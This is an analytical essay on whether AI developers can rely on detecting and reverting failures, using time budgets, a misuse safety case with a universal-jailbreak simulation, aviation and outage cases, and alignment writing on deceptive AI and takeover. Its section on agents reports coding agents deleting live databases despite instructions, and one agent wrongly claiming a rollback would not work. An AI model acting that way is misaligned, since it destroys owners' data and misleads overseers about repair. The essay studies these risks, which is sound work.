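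A reliable ability to recover does not by itself limit the harm. Suppose the chat company detects every fault at once and always completes a rollback in four hours. If one conversation in 100,000 gives a wrong dose, about 17 people receive one during those four hours. If one in 1,000 does, about 1,700 people receive one. The company recovers equally well in both cases, so to know that the harm will stay below a limit, it also needs reason to believe that serious faults will be rare enough. That reason has to come from knowledge of the model, much of it gathered before release.

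Systems can also fail because problems accumulate faster than people can deal with them, as Woods describes. Suppose the company's staff can investigate two serious reports a day, and a new model leads to three. After ten days, ten reports are waiting, and a new one will wait five days before anyone looks at it. Wildavsky's warning about overloading people's ability to respond applies here. A faster rollback would not shorten the wait, because the wait occurs before anyone orders a rollback.

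Woods lists two other ways in which adaptive organisations break down. Groups may work at cross-purposes. For instance, a product team might keep widening a release while the safety team is still investigating it. Organisations may also explain away evidence that their methods no longer work, as Woods thinks NASA did before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. An AI developer that had handled ten small failures well might likewise treat its record as proof that it could handle a failure of a different kind.

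### Two critics and the evidence

Leveson, whose criticisms of safety cases are described above, edited one of the first books on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but later rejected Hollnagel's account of the field. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Safety-I is a poor description of what safety engineers do, because they have long analysed hazards and designed them out before any accident. She instead treats safety as a control problem. Designers should identify the losses people want to avoid, work out which conditions could lead to them, and build the system to stay within safe limits even when people or machines behave unexpectedly.

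Leveson's approach lets operators be flexible but does not rely on them to make up for an unsafe design. In the chat company's case, she would presumably want software that stops a dangerous dose from reaching the customer, whether or not a pharmacist is watching. Her criticism is strongest for hazards that engineers can describe in advance and weaker for unforeseen failures, where designers cannot say which limits the system must respect.

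*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) is more hostile. Cooper, a safety consultant, groups Safety-II with two similar movements in workplace safety as the "New View". He found no peer-reviewed evidence on whether any of their proposals were valid, and concluded that nobody knew if they reduced accidents or injuries. He also complained that the movements had no practical methods of their own, and that their supporters resorted to Safety-I methods whenever they had a safety problem to solve.

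Hollnagel and a co-author had already conceded part of this in a passage that Cooper quotes, which describes Safety-II as a new perspective and not a new practice. EUROCONTROL likewise presents Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and expects organisations to keep most of their existing methods. This is a fair answer to the charge that Safety-II lacks tools, but it limits what a developer can claim. Adopting a perspective may help engineers notice problems, but it is not evidence that a particular system is safe.

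Defenders of this view dispute how to measure safety. Hollnagel argues that counting what goes wrong measures the lack of safety, not safety itself. *Resilience Engineering*, a page on his website, calls for researchers to study and assess resilient performance in its own right, not by contrast with older methods. They have a point, since a year without accidents may be due to luck. But people care about safety because they do not want to be hurt, so a theory of safety should eventually lead to fewer people being hurt.

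Woods points to a growing number of case studies, including emergency departments that reorganised themselves after a mass-casualty event. He also describes companies that run large internet services and accept small failures, even at busy times, because their staff learn from them how to spot trouble, contain it and restore service quickly. These cases show that the ability to adapt exists and that people can improve it, but not how often it fails, which someone judging a detect-and-revert claim needs to know.

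Cooper calls his article a position paper, and it covers research only up to 2020. It shows a lack of evidence that Safety-II works, not that Safety-II fails. He also has little reason to assume that traditional methods would pass the same test, since supporters of safety cases admit they have no conclusive evidence either. Evidence for Wildavsky's theory is also thin. Boin and colleagues observe that his *Searching for Safety* won much praise but never inspired much empirical work.

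A developer therefore cannot cite resilience engineering as proof that fast recovery keeps people safe. The developer would need evidence about its own service, such as how long each past failure lasted, how many people it reached, and how many of them were still harmed after it was corrected.

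## Stating the claim and its time budget

To turn "we will catch it" into a claim that can fail, a developer has to specify the type of failure, the exposure, the response time, and a limit on the harm people suffer before the correction takes effect. The developer should set that limit by judging how much harm is acceptable. If it instead measures its response time and sets the limit at whatever harm can occur in that time, it will always appear to succeed.

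The limit determines the time budget, which is the longest response time that still keeps harm within the limit. When harm occurs at a steady rate, the calculation is a simple division:

time budget = harm limit ÷ (daily exposure × harms per unit of exposure)

The developer meets its claim only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time budget

The time budget starts when the failure occurs. How long the failure goes unnoticed depends partly on detection sensitivity, the share of harmful events that raise an alert someone acts on.

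### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a new chat model that handles two million conversations a day, and one in every 100,000 harms someone. That makes 20 harms a day, or 80 if the company takes four days to respond. If it had released the model to only 5% of users, there would have been 4 harms in the same four days.

The daily number of harms may also grow, for example if users share a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained or filtered to refuse. If the number doubles each day, the four days bring 20, 40, 80 and 160 harms, or 300 in total. A fifth day would add 320, more than the first four combined.

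| Release | Harms on the first day | Harms in four days | Time budget for a limit of 50 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, steady rate | 20 | 80 | 2.5 days |
| 5% of users, steady rate | 1 | 4 | 50 days |
| All users, doubling daily | 20 | 300 | 1.8 days |
| 5% of users, doubling daily | 1 | 15 | 5.7 days |

If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the 5% rollout gives the company twenty times as long to respond as a full release would, but if harm doubles daily, it adds only about four days. A developer who relies on a staged rollout should ask whether the failure can spread.

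The company that gave out wrong medicine doses took 53 hours to respond. That would be just fast enough on this smaller service, where a steady rate of harm and a limit of 50 harms give a budget of 60 hours. The company itself had five times as many harms a day, so its budget was only 12 hours.

These figures are averages. If the smaller company expects 80 harms in four days and sets its limit at 80, it will exceed the limit nearly half the time by chance alone. To stay within 80 at least 95% of the time, it would have to respond in about 3.3 days, assuming the harms occur independently. Response times also vary, so a company that averages three days can still exceed its limit if a fault that starts before a public holiday takes six days to fix.

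Before release, the company also has to estimate how often the model will cause harm. If the true rate is one conversation in 10,000, the time budget for 50 harms falls from two and a half days to six hours, although a more frequent fault is also easier to notice. The company also needs a second limit, on either the yearly total or the number of failures, because ten failures a year could each stay within 50 harms and together harm 500 people.

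### How long a car can tolerate a fault

Car engineers work with a similar deadline. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls it the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect and react to the fault within that time.

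According to nvdungx, an engineer who posts notes on the standard, engineers calculate the interval as if no safety mechanism existed, then compare it with the fault handling time, which is the time to detect the fault plus the time to react. Suppose a steering fault could push a car out of its lane in 0.5 seconds. If the car needs 0.2 seconds to detect the fault and 0.2 seconds to switch off the faulty motor, it meets the deadline with 0.1 seconds to spare.

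The interval is the minimum across all hazardous events the fault could cause. A steering fault on an empty road may cause no harm for several seconds, but engineers have to plan for a car with a lorry beside it. An AI developer should likewise set the time budget by the fastest harm a failure could cause, even if most of the harm would be slow.

The car standard sets a stricter time limit than a detect-and-revert claim does. Its limit ends at the first possible hazardous event, while the chat company's ends at the fiftieth harm. The first person to ask about a medicine after an update might be told the wrong dose, so under the car standard the company would have almost no time. Only a check on each answer before the customer reads it could be fast enough. A developer who offers to correct a fault within 50 harms is asking people to accept some harm, and should say so.

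Engineers also find the interval hard to measure. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify and divide the interval but offers very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

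To reduce the guesswork, Jones and colleagues score the danger of a driving situation from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, relative speed, visibility and traffic. Engineers choose a score that counts as the start of the hazard, introduce a fault in a test or simulation, and time how long the car takes to reach that score. The shortest time becomes the interval. The choice of score is still a judgment, but outsiders can now see it and dispute it.

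AI developers often have trouble determining when the interval starts and ends. A company knows when it installed an update, but a jailbreak starts to matter when someone discovers it, perhaps weeks before the company hears of it. The harm may also occur weeks after the conversation.

### A safety case with a one-month deadline

The safety case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes a deadline. In it, a hypothetical developer runs an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks identities and bans accounts. It must then show that the remaining risk, measured for instance in expected deaths per year, stays below a threshold.

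Three claims in the safety case depend on time. The first is that the developer will correct the deployment within one month of finding that risk is rising towards the threshold. The second is that the developer's tests give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead. The third is that this estimate is currently below the threshold. If all three remain true, the developer will make each correction before the risk reaches the threshold.

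The paper gives two starting points for the month. In the summary, the month starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full safety case, it starts when the developer identifies risk already above the threshold, which would leave people exposed to too much risk for up to a month. The argument works only with the earlier start. The developer's policies in the paper support that reading, since they require a correction whenever a test predicts that risk will cross the threshold.

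Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary. A real developer would replace it with a conservative estimate of the time it needs. They cite the developer's policy of meeting the deadline as evidence that it will, but a policy is closer to a promise than to proof. They also suggest in a footnote that developers practise their response before release. Records of several surprise drills, each finished within a month, would be much better evidence.

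### How the uplift model estimates risk

The developer in the example pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Their results show how much time the safeguards would cost an attacker. An uplift model then converts that time into an estimate of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The function *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after a person spends time *t* on it, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

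In this model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests to an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same number of requests takes *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading the safeguards. An attacker who persists eventually reaches the same chance of success, but more attackers will have given up by then.

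Suppose that a novice who makes two requests a day for 30 days has a 10% chance of success, and that evading the safeguards takes another 45 days. Of the 20 people who try each year, ten would keep going for 30 days, but only two would keep going for 75. If nobody can succeed with fewer than 60 requests and extra requests don't help, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from one a year to 0.2.

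Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. Causing large-scale harm takes a novice at least two weeks. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and the attempts are spread evenly over time. Each attempt is independent of the others. The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. They make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little by making more.

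They admit that some of these assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by assuming more attempts than it expects. That may be difficult for the assumption that attempts are independent, since people who share a working method will tend to succeed together. An assistant might also persuade someone to try who would otherwise have thought the task hopeless.

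### Three months after the safeguards collapse

The authors use the model to simulate a disaster for the developer, the release of a universal jailbreak that gets the assistant to answer any request as if it had no safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times. Averaged over many runs of their example, risk rises after the release and crosses the threshold three months later. They conclude that a one-month response is fast enough, because a developer who cannot repair the safeguards in that time can still restrict access to the assistant.

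Risk takes three months to cross the threshold because the attackers are slow. Someone halfway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears will work faster from then on, but still has a lot left to do. The developer's time budget therefore depends on how quickly other people can do harm, which the developer can only estimate.

The simulation adds three assumptions to the model's six. It assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the unprotected version. It also assumes that a person's rate of progress depends only on how far they have got and which assistant they are using, and that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. This last assumption is doubtful, because news of a jailbreak could attract people who had not planned to try, and risk would cross the threshold sooner. The simulation also includes only one collapse of the safeguards, while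 real misusers may look for a new method as soon as the developer blocks the old one.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month to correct it begins only when the developer identifies the danger. That leaves about two months to notice. If attackers trade the jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the developer finds out, a correction one month later will be too late. Under the proposal, the red team would keep working after release and search social media and black markets for new methods, but the claim that it would find one within two months needs separate evidence.

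The three-month figure comes from one set of example values, not from real-world measurements, and the paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A developer who adapts the model should try a range of plausible values and plan for the shorter results.

The argument also covers only harms that take days or weeks of work with the assistant. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month would be too long. The paper says a developer probably could not update its safeguards fast enough in such cases, and it leaves the problem as "an open question for future work". A developer who cites this safety case for a fast harm, such as some kinds of cyberattack, is therefore going beyond what the paper claims.

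More capable AI could make harms develop faster. If a better assistant let novices work three times as fast, and everything in the simulation sped up to match, risk would cross the threshold after one month, leaving the developer no time to notice. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will accelerate AI research until people have "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to problems. They suggest that AI may need to take over more of the safety work, which could speed up the response but would require evidence that the AI does that work reliably.

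### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Eight days later the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to regain control. Boeing started redesigning the software while the rest of the fleet kept flying.

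In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force. The estimate appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. In its decision form, which the U.S. House of Representatives published with a hearing record, the FAA called the risk to the fleet "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines received the new software. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board.

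The estimate of fifteen crashes covered the whole life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but only 387 were in service by March 2019. If the risk is the same for each aircraft in each year, the estimate is equivalent to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). Flying 387 aircraft for the seven months from December to July amounts to about 226 aircraft-years, which gives roughly a 2% chance of a crash before the fix. The committee's staff translated the estimate into one crash every two years, but that rate applies to the full future fleet and greatly overstates the risk of keeping the existing aircraft in service until the fix.

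The estimated 2% chance of another crash depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If one in ten failed, the chance would be about 20%. This dependence is a more serious problem than whether to accept a 2% chance, which people can reasonably disagree about.

The FAA had little basis for assuming one in 100. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, although FAA guidance expects pilots to react in four. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automated systems, told Congress that the emergency directive did not mention MCAS by name or explain how it used the sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked quantified data on pilots' reactions to abnormal situations, according to a summary by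 HSToday.

The aircraft's record should also have made the FAA suspicious of its estimate, which implied one crash every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 240 of the aircraft were in service at the time of the first crash. Even if all of them had been flying for the full 17 months since the model's first commercial flight, they would have accumulated only 340 aircraft-years. A single crash is weak evidence, and the directive may have made pilots better prepared, but the gap was almost thirtyfold.

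Some FAA engineers suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days if the Boeing 737 Max was not fixed, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. The figure did not go through managerial review because it lacked detailed flight data. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than any other major regulator.

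The US National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes aviation's version of the time budget, the "Outer Marker Time", which is how long a problem can go uncorrected before the risk reaches the FAA's guideline. The study found that the FAA based its decisions on single best estimates without fully considering the uncertainty, and had no documented process for independent review. When the range of plausible risks falls on both sides of the guideline, the Academies suggest that the FAA collect more data or rely more on safety margins and backups. Because so little was known about how pilots would react in the 737 MAX, a wider safety margin would have shortened the time the FAA could wait for a correction.

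The estimate of the response time was also too optimistic. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", which meant early January. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing was aiming for 12 April when the second crash occurred, in Ethiopia. The FAA approved the aircraft's return to service on 18 November 2020. Much of that delay came from the wider review after the second crash, but by the time of that crash Boeing had already missed its first date by two months.

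Exposure also grew during the wait. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, enlarging the fleet by about 60%. At a constant risk per aircraft, that shortens the time budget by more than a third. The FAA and Boeing could have paused deliveries without grounding any aircraft already in service.

The FAA could also ground the fleet within days, a much faster correction than new software. It could have allowed flights to continue only until the date Boeing first suggested. If no fix was installed by early January, two months before the second crash, the FAA would have had to ground the aircraft or justify a new deadline.

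## Sorting harms by whether they can be undone

A company can correct its system within the time budget and still leave much of the damage in place. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

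Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, so they could not download a correction. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explains that somebody had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the file by hand. Microsoft released a tool for making a repair USB stick to speed up the work, though SecurityWeek noted that users needed a working Windows computer with administrator rights to make one.

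According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the number of Windows machines running its software was back to about 99% of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days after the update. That figure includes machines the update never reached, so it does not show how many of the 8.5 million were still broken. Repairs also couldn't undo all the harm. Airlines had cancelled thousands of flights, and a passenger who missed a funeral could not attend it later.

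Anyone judging a detect-and-revert claim should therefore ask separately how long the system will keep causing harm and how long the people affected will take to recover, bearing in mind that some never will.

### Four classes of harm

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort AI agents' actions by how reversible they are. They say the earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone has a complete record of it, the person or system responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

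Their scheme deliberately leaves out how serious a harm is. A developer who has to keep harm within a limit also needs to know its size, which suggests four classes. For each foreseeable failure, the developer can work down this table and stop at the first question it can answer "yes" with evidence.

| Class | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully undone | Can the company restore everything exactly, before any outsider has seen or relied on the change? | An agent garbles a private report, and the company restores a saved copy |
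| Compensable | Can the company make up for the harm at a known, limited cost, in a way the person affected would accept? | An agent pays an invoice twice, and the supplier returns the money |
| Permanent but small and countable | Can the company count the harms, keep the total within its limit, and stop the number growing by correcting the system? | An agent deletes the only copy of a teacher's notes |
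| Permanent and large or spreading | (Everything else) | A model gives out instructions for making a dangerous virus, and people copy them |

In a real case like that of the teacher's notes, an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. "Small" here refers to the total harm, however much a loss matters to the person who suffers it. Cases of permanent liver damage from a wrong dose can be counted, but a company would have to keep them under a very low limit to call the total small.

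Nobody can recall published model weights or knowledge that a model has already disclosed.

Waghmare and Sufi classify a failure with several effects by the worst one, and they treat unrecognised actions as irreversible. Both rules are sensible for a developer. Waghmare and Sufi also let whoever is in charge of the agent decide whether compensation is good enough, which is reasonable when only that person bears the loss. If someone else bears it, the victim should decide.

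A reversible harm can also become irreversible over time. A company can restore a deleted file until its backup expires, and can correct a wrong dose until the customer swallows the tablets. A developer who calls a harm reversible should state how long it stays reversible.

Counting reversible actions can be misleading. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 wrong actions before the company stops it. The company restores 900 files from saved copies and recovers 80 duplicate payments. It can't restore another 19 files, which had no copies, or take back an email that gave a stranger the medical records of 50,000 patients. The company has reversed 98% of the actions, but the email did most of the harm.

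Fast correction is most useful for harms that the developer can reverse or compensate for. For permanent harms that it can count, the developer can use the time budget to work out how many people will suffer them before the correction. If one event could do large or spreading damage, the developer has to prevent it or consider delaying release, since postponing an irreversible choice is itself valuable when the developer will learn more in the meantime.

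### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms build up without any single event that could trigger an alarm. Suppose a chat assistant has five million users and each month leads one in 1,000 of them to rely on it instead of their friends. No single conversation looks like a failure, but after a year about 60,000 people have become dependent. Restoring an earlier model will not bring back their friendships, and suddenly losing the assistant may also hurt them.

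Bad advice causes harm when someone acts on it. If a person resigns on Tuesday because of a chatbot's advice, a rollback on Wednesday doesn't help them. Suppose that each day, half of the people who have received bad advice but not yet acted on it do so. If the company completes a rollback after 53 hours, about 78% of those who received the advice at the start will have already acted on it. The company could still help the other 22%, but only by contacting them.

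*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the older example of leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but it also harmed people's brains, which became clear only after decades of large-scale use. Neither a short laboratory test of the fuel nor a staged rollout lasting a few weeks would have revealed the harm.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), drew a related distinction in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". The developer can then collect data on the system's errors and retrain it before the errors add up to anything serious. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions could do irreversible damage before the developer can retrain the system. A situation is therefore low-stakes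 only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions. Let *ρ* be the most that any one decision can cost, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that is properly aligned, within

constant × ρ × k × √T

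The product *ρk* is the most damage the system can do before retraining. The bound is useful only if *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake. The bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems, but Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect one for neural networks.

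The calculation uses the harm from the worst possible decision, not the average. The chat company handled about 22 million conversations in the 53 hours before its rollback. If any of them could have cost a life, *ρk* is 22 million lives, even though only about 220 people received a wrong dose. To show that its stakes are low, the company would have to make the worst possible answer less dangerous, for instance by checking every dose, as well as correct faults within 53 hours.

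Low stakes do not guarantee a good outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people could not understand the many small steps that make up each change, because retraining corrects only the errors that somebody recognises.

### When trial and error fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reasons that if this works for advanced AI, people will probably survive, because they will notice and solve the problems. He thinks AI is most likely to kill everyone if trial and error fails, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on how trial and error could fail.

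AI capabilities could jump suddenly, or an AI could behave well in order to deceive its developers. People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, sharing the plans, and only later learning that anyone can turn the generator into a bomb.

The most relevant possibility for detect-and-revert is that corrections hide problems. In Wentworth's example, a software executive rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard, so the developers stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's approval works the same way, because it rewards faults that people overlook. If the chat company retrained its assistant to reduce complaints, the assistant might learn to give wrong doses more convincingly. Complaints would fall, and the company would think it had fixed the problem.

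Some readers objected that trial and error can partly work, since training on approval can remove some faults while hiding others, and may on balance make a system safer. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more optimistic, and argues that developers can solve "the problem of catching and fixing misalignment" even if they can't solve alignment itself.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, accepts that nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, but points out that developers can learn from smaller ones, as they might if they caught an AI trying and failing to take over. People landed on the moon at the first attempt because they had practised under safer conditions that were similar enough to the real landing. Whether safe experiments with AI are similar enough to the dangerous case is a separate question.

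Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability*, doubts that an AI's good behavior while it is weak shows how it would behave once it is powerful. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. Similarly, an AI that knows it is too weak to take over may behave well for that reason alone. Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn from weaker systems. One reply to the essay observes that the disagreement is about how much of that learning would carry over, which historical analogies cannot settle.

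*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Max Harms, 2025) roughly estimates the chance of success for an extremely careful team that starts with a fairly powerful AI which mostly accepts correction. It assigns the team a 75% chance of avoiding disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 30% from confusion about what the team is aiming for. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance of success. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes the three dangers are independent. Wentworth replied that training might reward an AI for appearing to search its own thinking for problems, whether or not it really did.

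None of these writers suggests that anyone could reverse a successful AI takeover. A developer can cite past corrections as evidence that it learns from failures, but it cannot count on correcting a takeover.

### Agents that deleted data

AI agents that write software already do damage faster than people can respond. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. An agent's account of the damage is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone can repair it.

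Other owners were less fortunate. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent that reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, destroying months of editing.

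An agent running in Cursor, a coding tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. At that rate, about 466 files a second, a person who took ten seconds to notice and stop the agent would lose more than 4,600 files. At these speeds, recovery depends on backups made beforehand.

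Trying to undo a mistake can also make it worse. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to reverse an earlier error, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

These cases show that a developer cannot assume a deletion is reversible just because backups exist. News outlets pick out dramatic losses, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents delete data or how often backups restore all of it.

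### What undo systems can reach

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always restore an agent's working memory by removing the most recent part, but can only partly undo the agent's changes to the world. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built software to make more of those changes reversible. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the command beforehand, so their software lets the agent act, shows the user the result and offers an undo.

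For databases, GoEX can hold a change open until the user approves it, which makes the undo reliable but may keep other users waiting. Alternatively, the AI model can write a command to reverse the change, which GoEX tests on a small imitation of the database. This is faster, but the reversal isn't guaranteed to work. For files, GoEX saves earlier versions. For web services, it records which reversals have worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get each one wrong once, but even one failure is too many when the only copy of a file is at stake.

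Where no undo exists, the proposed fallback is "damage confinement", which means limiting what the agent can do. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them, or order pizza but not use a bank account.

Later systems extend these ideas to whole tasks, including two described in *POLAR* (2026). SagaLLM, from 2025, prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS, from 2026, records what agents have done and uses a separate agent to undo those actions when a measure of severity gets worse. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) instead holds back irreversible effects until software has checked the whole task. That would prevent some harmful emails from being sent, but only if the check recognises them as harmful.

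These methods can reverse edits to files with saved copies and database changes that nobody has built on. They can often compensate for a payment or a booking if the other party cooperates. They cannot unsend an email that someone has read, or restore a file that nobody copied. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback.

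A successful undo can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added another person's edit, and then restored the original file. This erased the other person's edit every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's changes when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed.

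The tests used small artificial files and databases, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. Sorting actions in advance is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. A developer who relies on such labels should test whether each important action can be undone, including after other people have changed the same data.

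## When irreversible harm makes waiting worth its cost

If a failure could do permanent harm, a developer who expects to learn more soon may be better off waiting, even when releasing the model now looks worthwhile on average. Quasi-option value is the extra value of postponing an irreversible choice when the decision-maker will learn more in the meantime.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land whose future value was unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace a forest's unknown value with the average of its possible values make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because they ignore the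 chance to find out the real value first.

According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, waiting has quasi-option value only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. A developer who delays a release for a year but runs no new tests may therefore gain nothing by waiting.

### A release that looks profitable

Suppose a developer can release a finished model this year or next, and only these two years count. There is an 80% chance that the model is benign and brings benefits worth 10 in each year of use. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case releasing it in either year causes a permanent loss of 50. The average value of releasing it now is

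0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6

The release looks profitable. But suppose another year of testing would reveal the truth. The developer would then release the model only if it was benign, and would get one year of benefits:

0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting gives up benefits worth 8 on average but avoids an average loss of 10, so it is better by 2. With these payoffs, releasing immediately is worthwhile on average if the chance of harm is below about 29%, but it is better than waiting only if the chance is below about 17%. A developer who asks only whether the release is worthwhile will release too early when the chance is between those figures.

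Waiting is worth 8 only if the tests never miss a harmful model. If they miss one in five harmful models, and the developer releases every model that passes, waiting is worth 6, the same as releasing now. A developer who proposes to wait should therefore say what it will test and how often those tests catch a harmful model.

### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the model for a piece of wild land. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a slightly more general version that fits the example above.

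Let *x₁* be 1 if the developer releases the model in the first period and 0 if it waits. If it waits, it chooses again in the second period, and *x₂* is 1 for release and 0 for holding back. Nobody can undo a release, so if *x₁* is 1, *x₂* must be 1 too. Let *θ* be the truth about the model and *v(x₁, x₂, θ)* the total value over both periods. The developer has three values to compare, where E means the average over the possible truths:

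release now = E[*v*(1, 1, *θ*)]

wait without learning = the larger of E[*v*(0, 0, *θ*)] and E[*v*(0, 1, *θ*)]

wait and learn = E[the larger of *v*(0, 0, *θ*) and *v*(0, 1, *θ*)]

Quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. It is never negative, because a developer who learns the truth can pick the best action for it, which is at least as good as having to pick one action for every possible truth. In the example, releasing the model next year without having learned anything would lose 2 on average, so the developer would hold it back and get 0. Waiting and learning is worth 8, so the quasi-option value is 8 − 0 = 8.

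Traeger shows that the developer should wait if the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value" exceeds the value of releasing now instead of never. The simple option value is what the developer gains from being able to release later even if it learns nothing. Here the quasi-option value is 8 and the simple option value is 0. Their sum exceeds the value of releasing now instead of never, which is 6, so the developer should wait.

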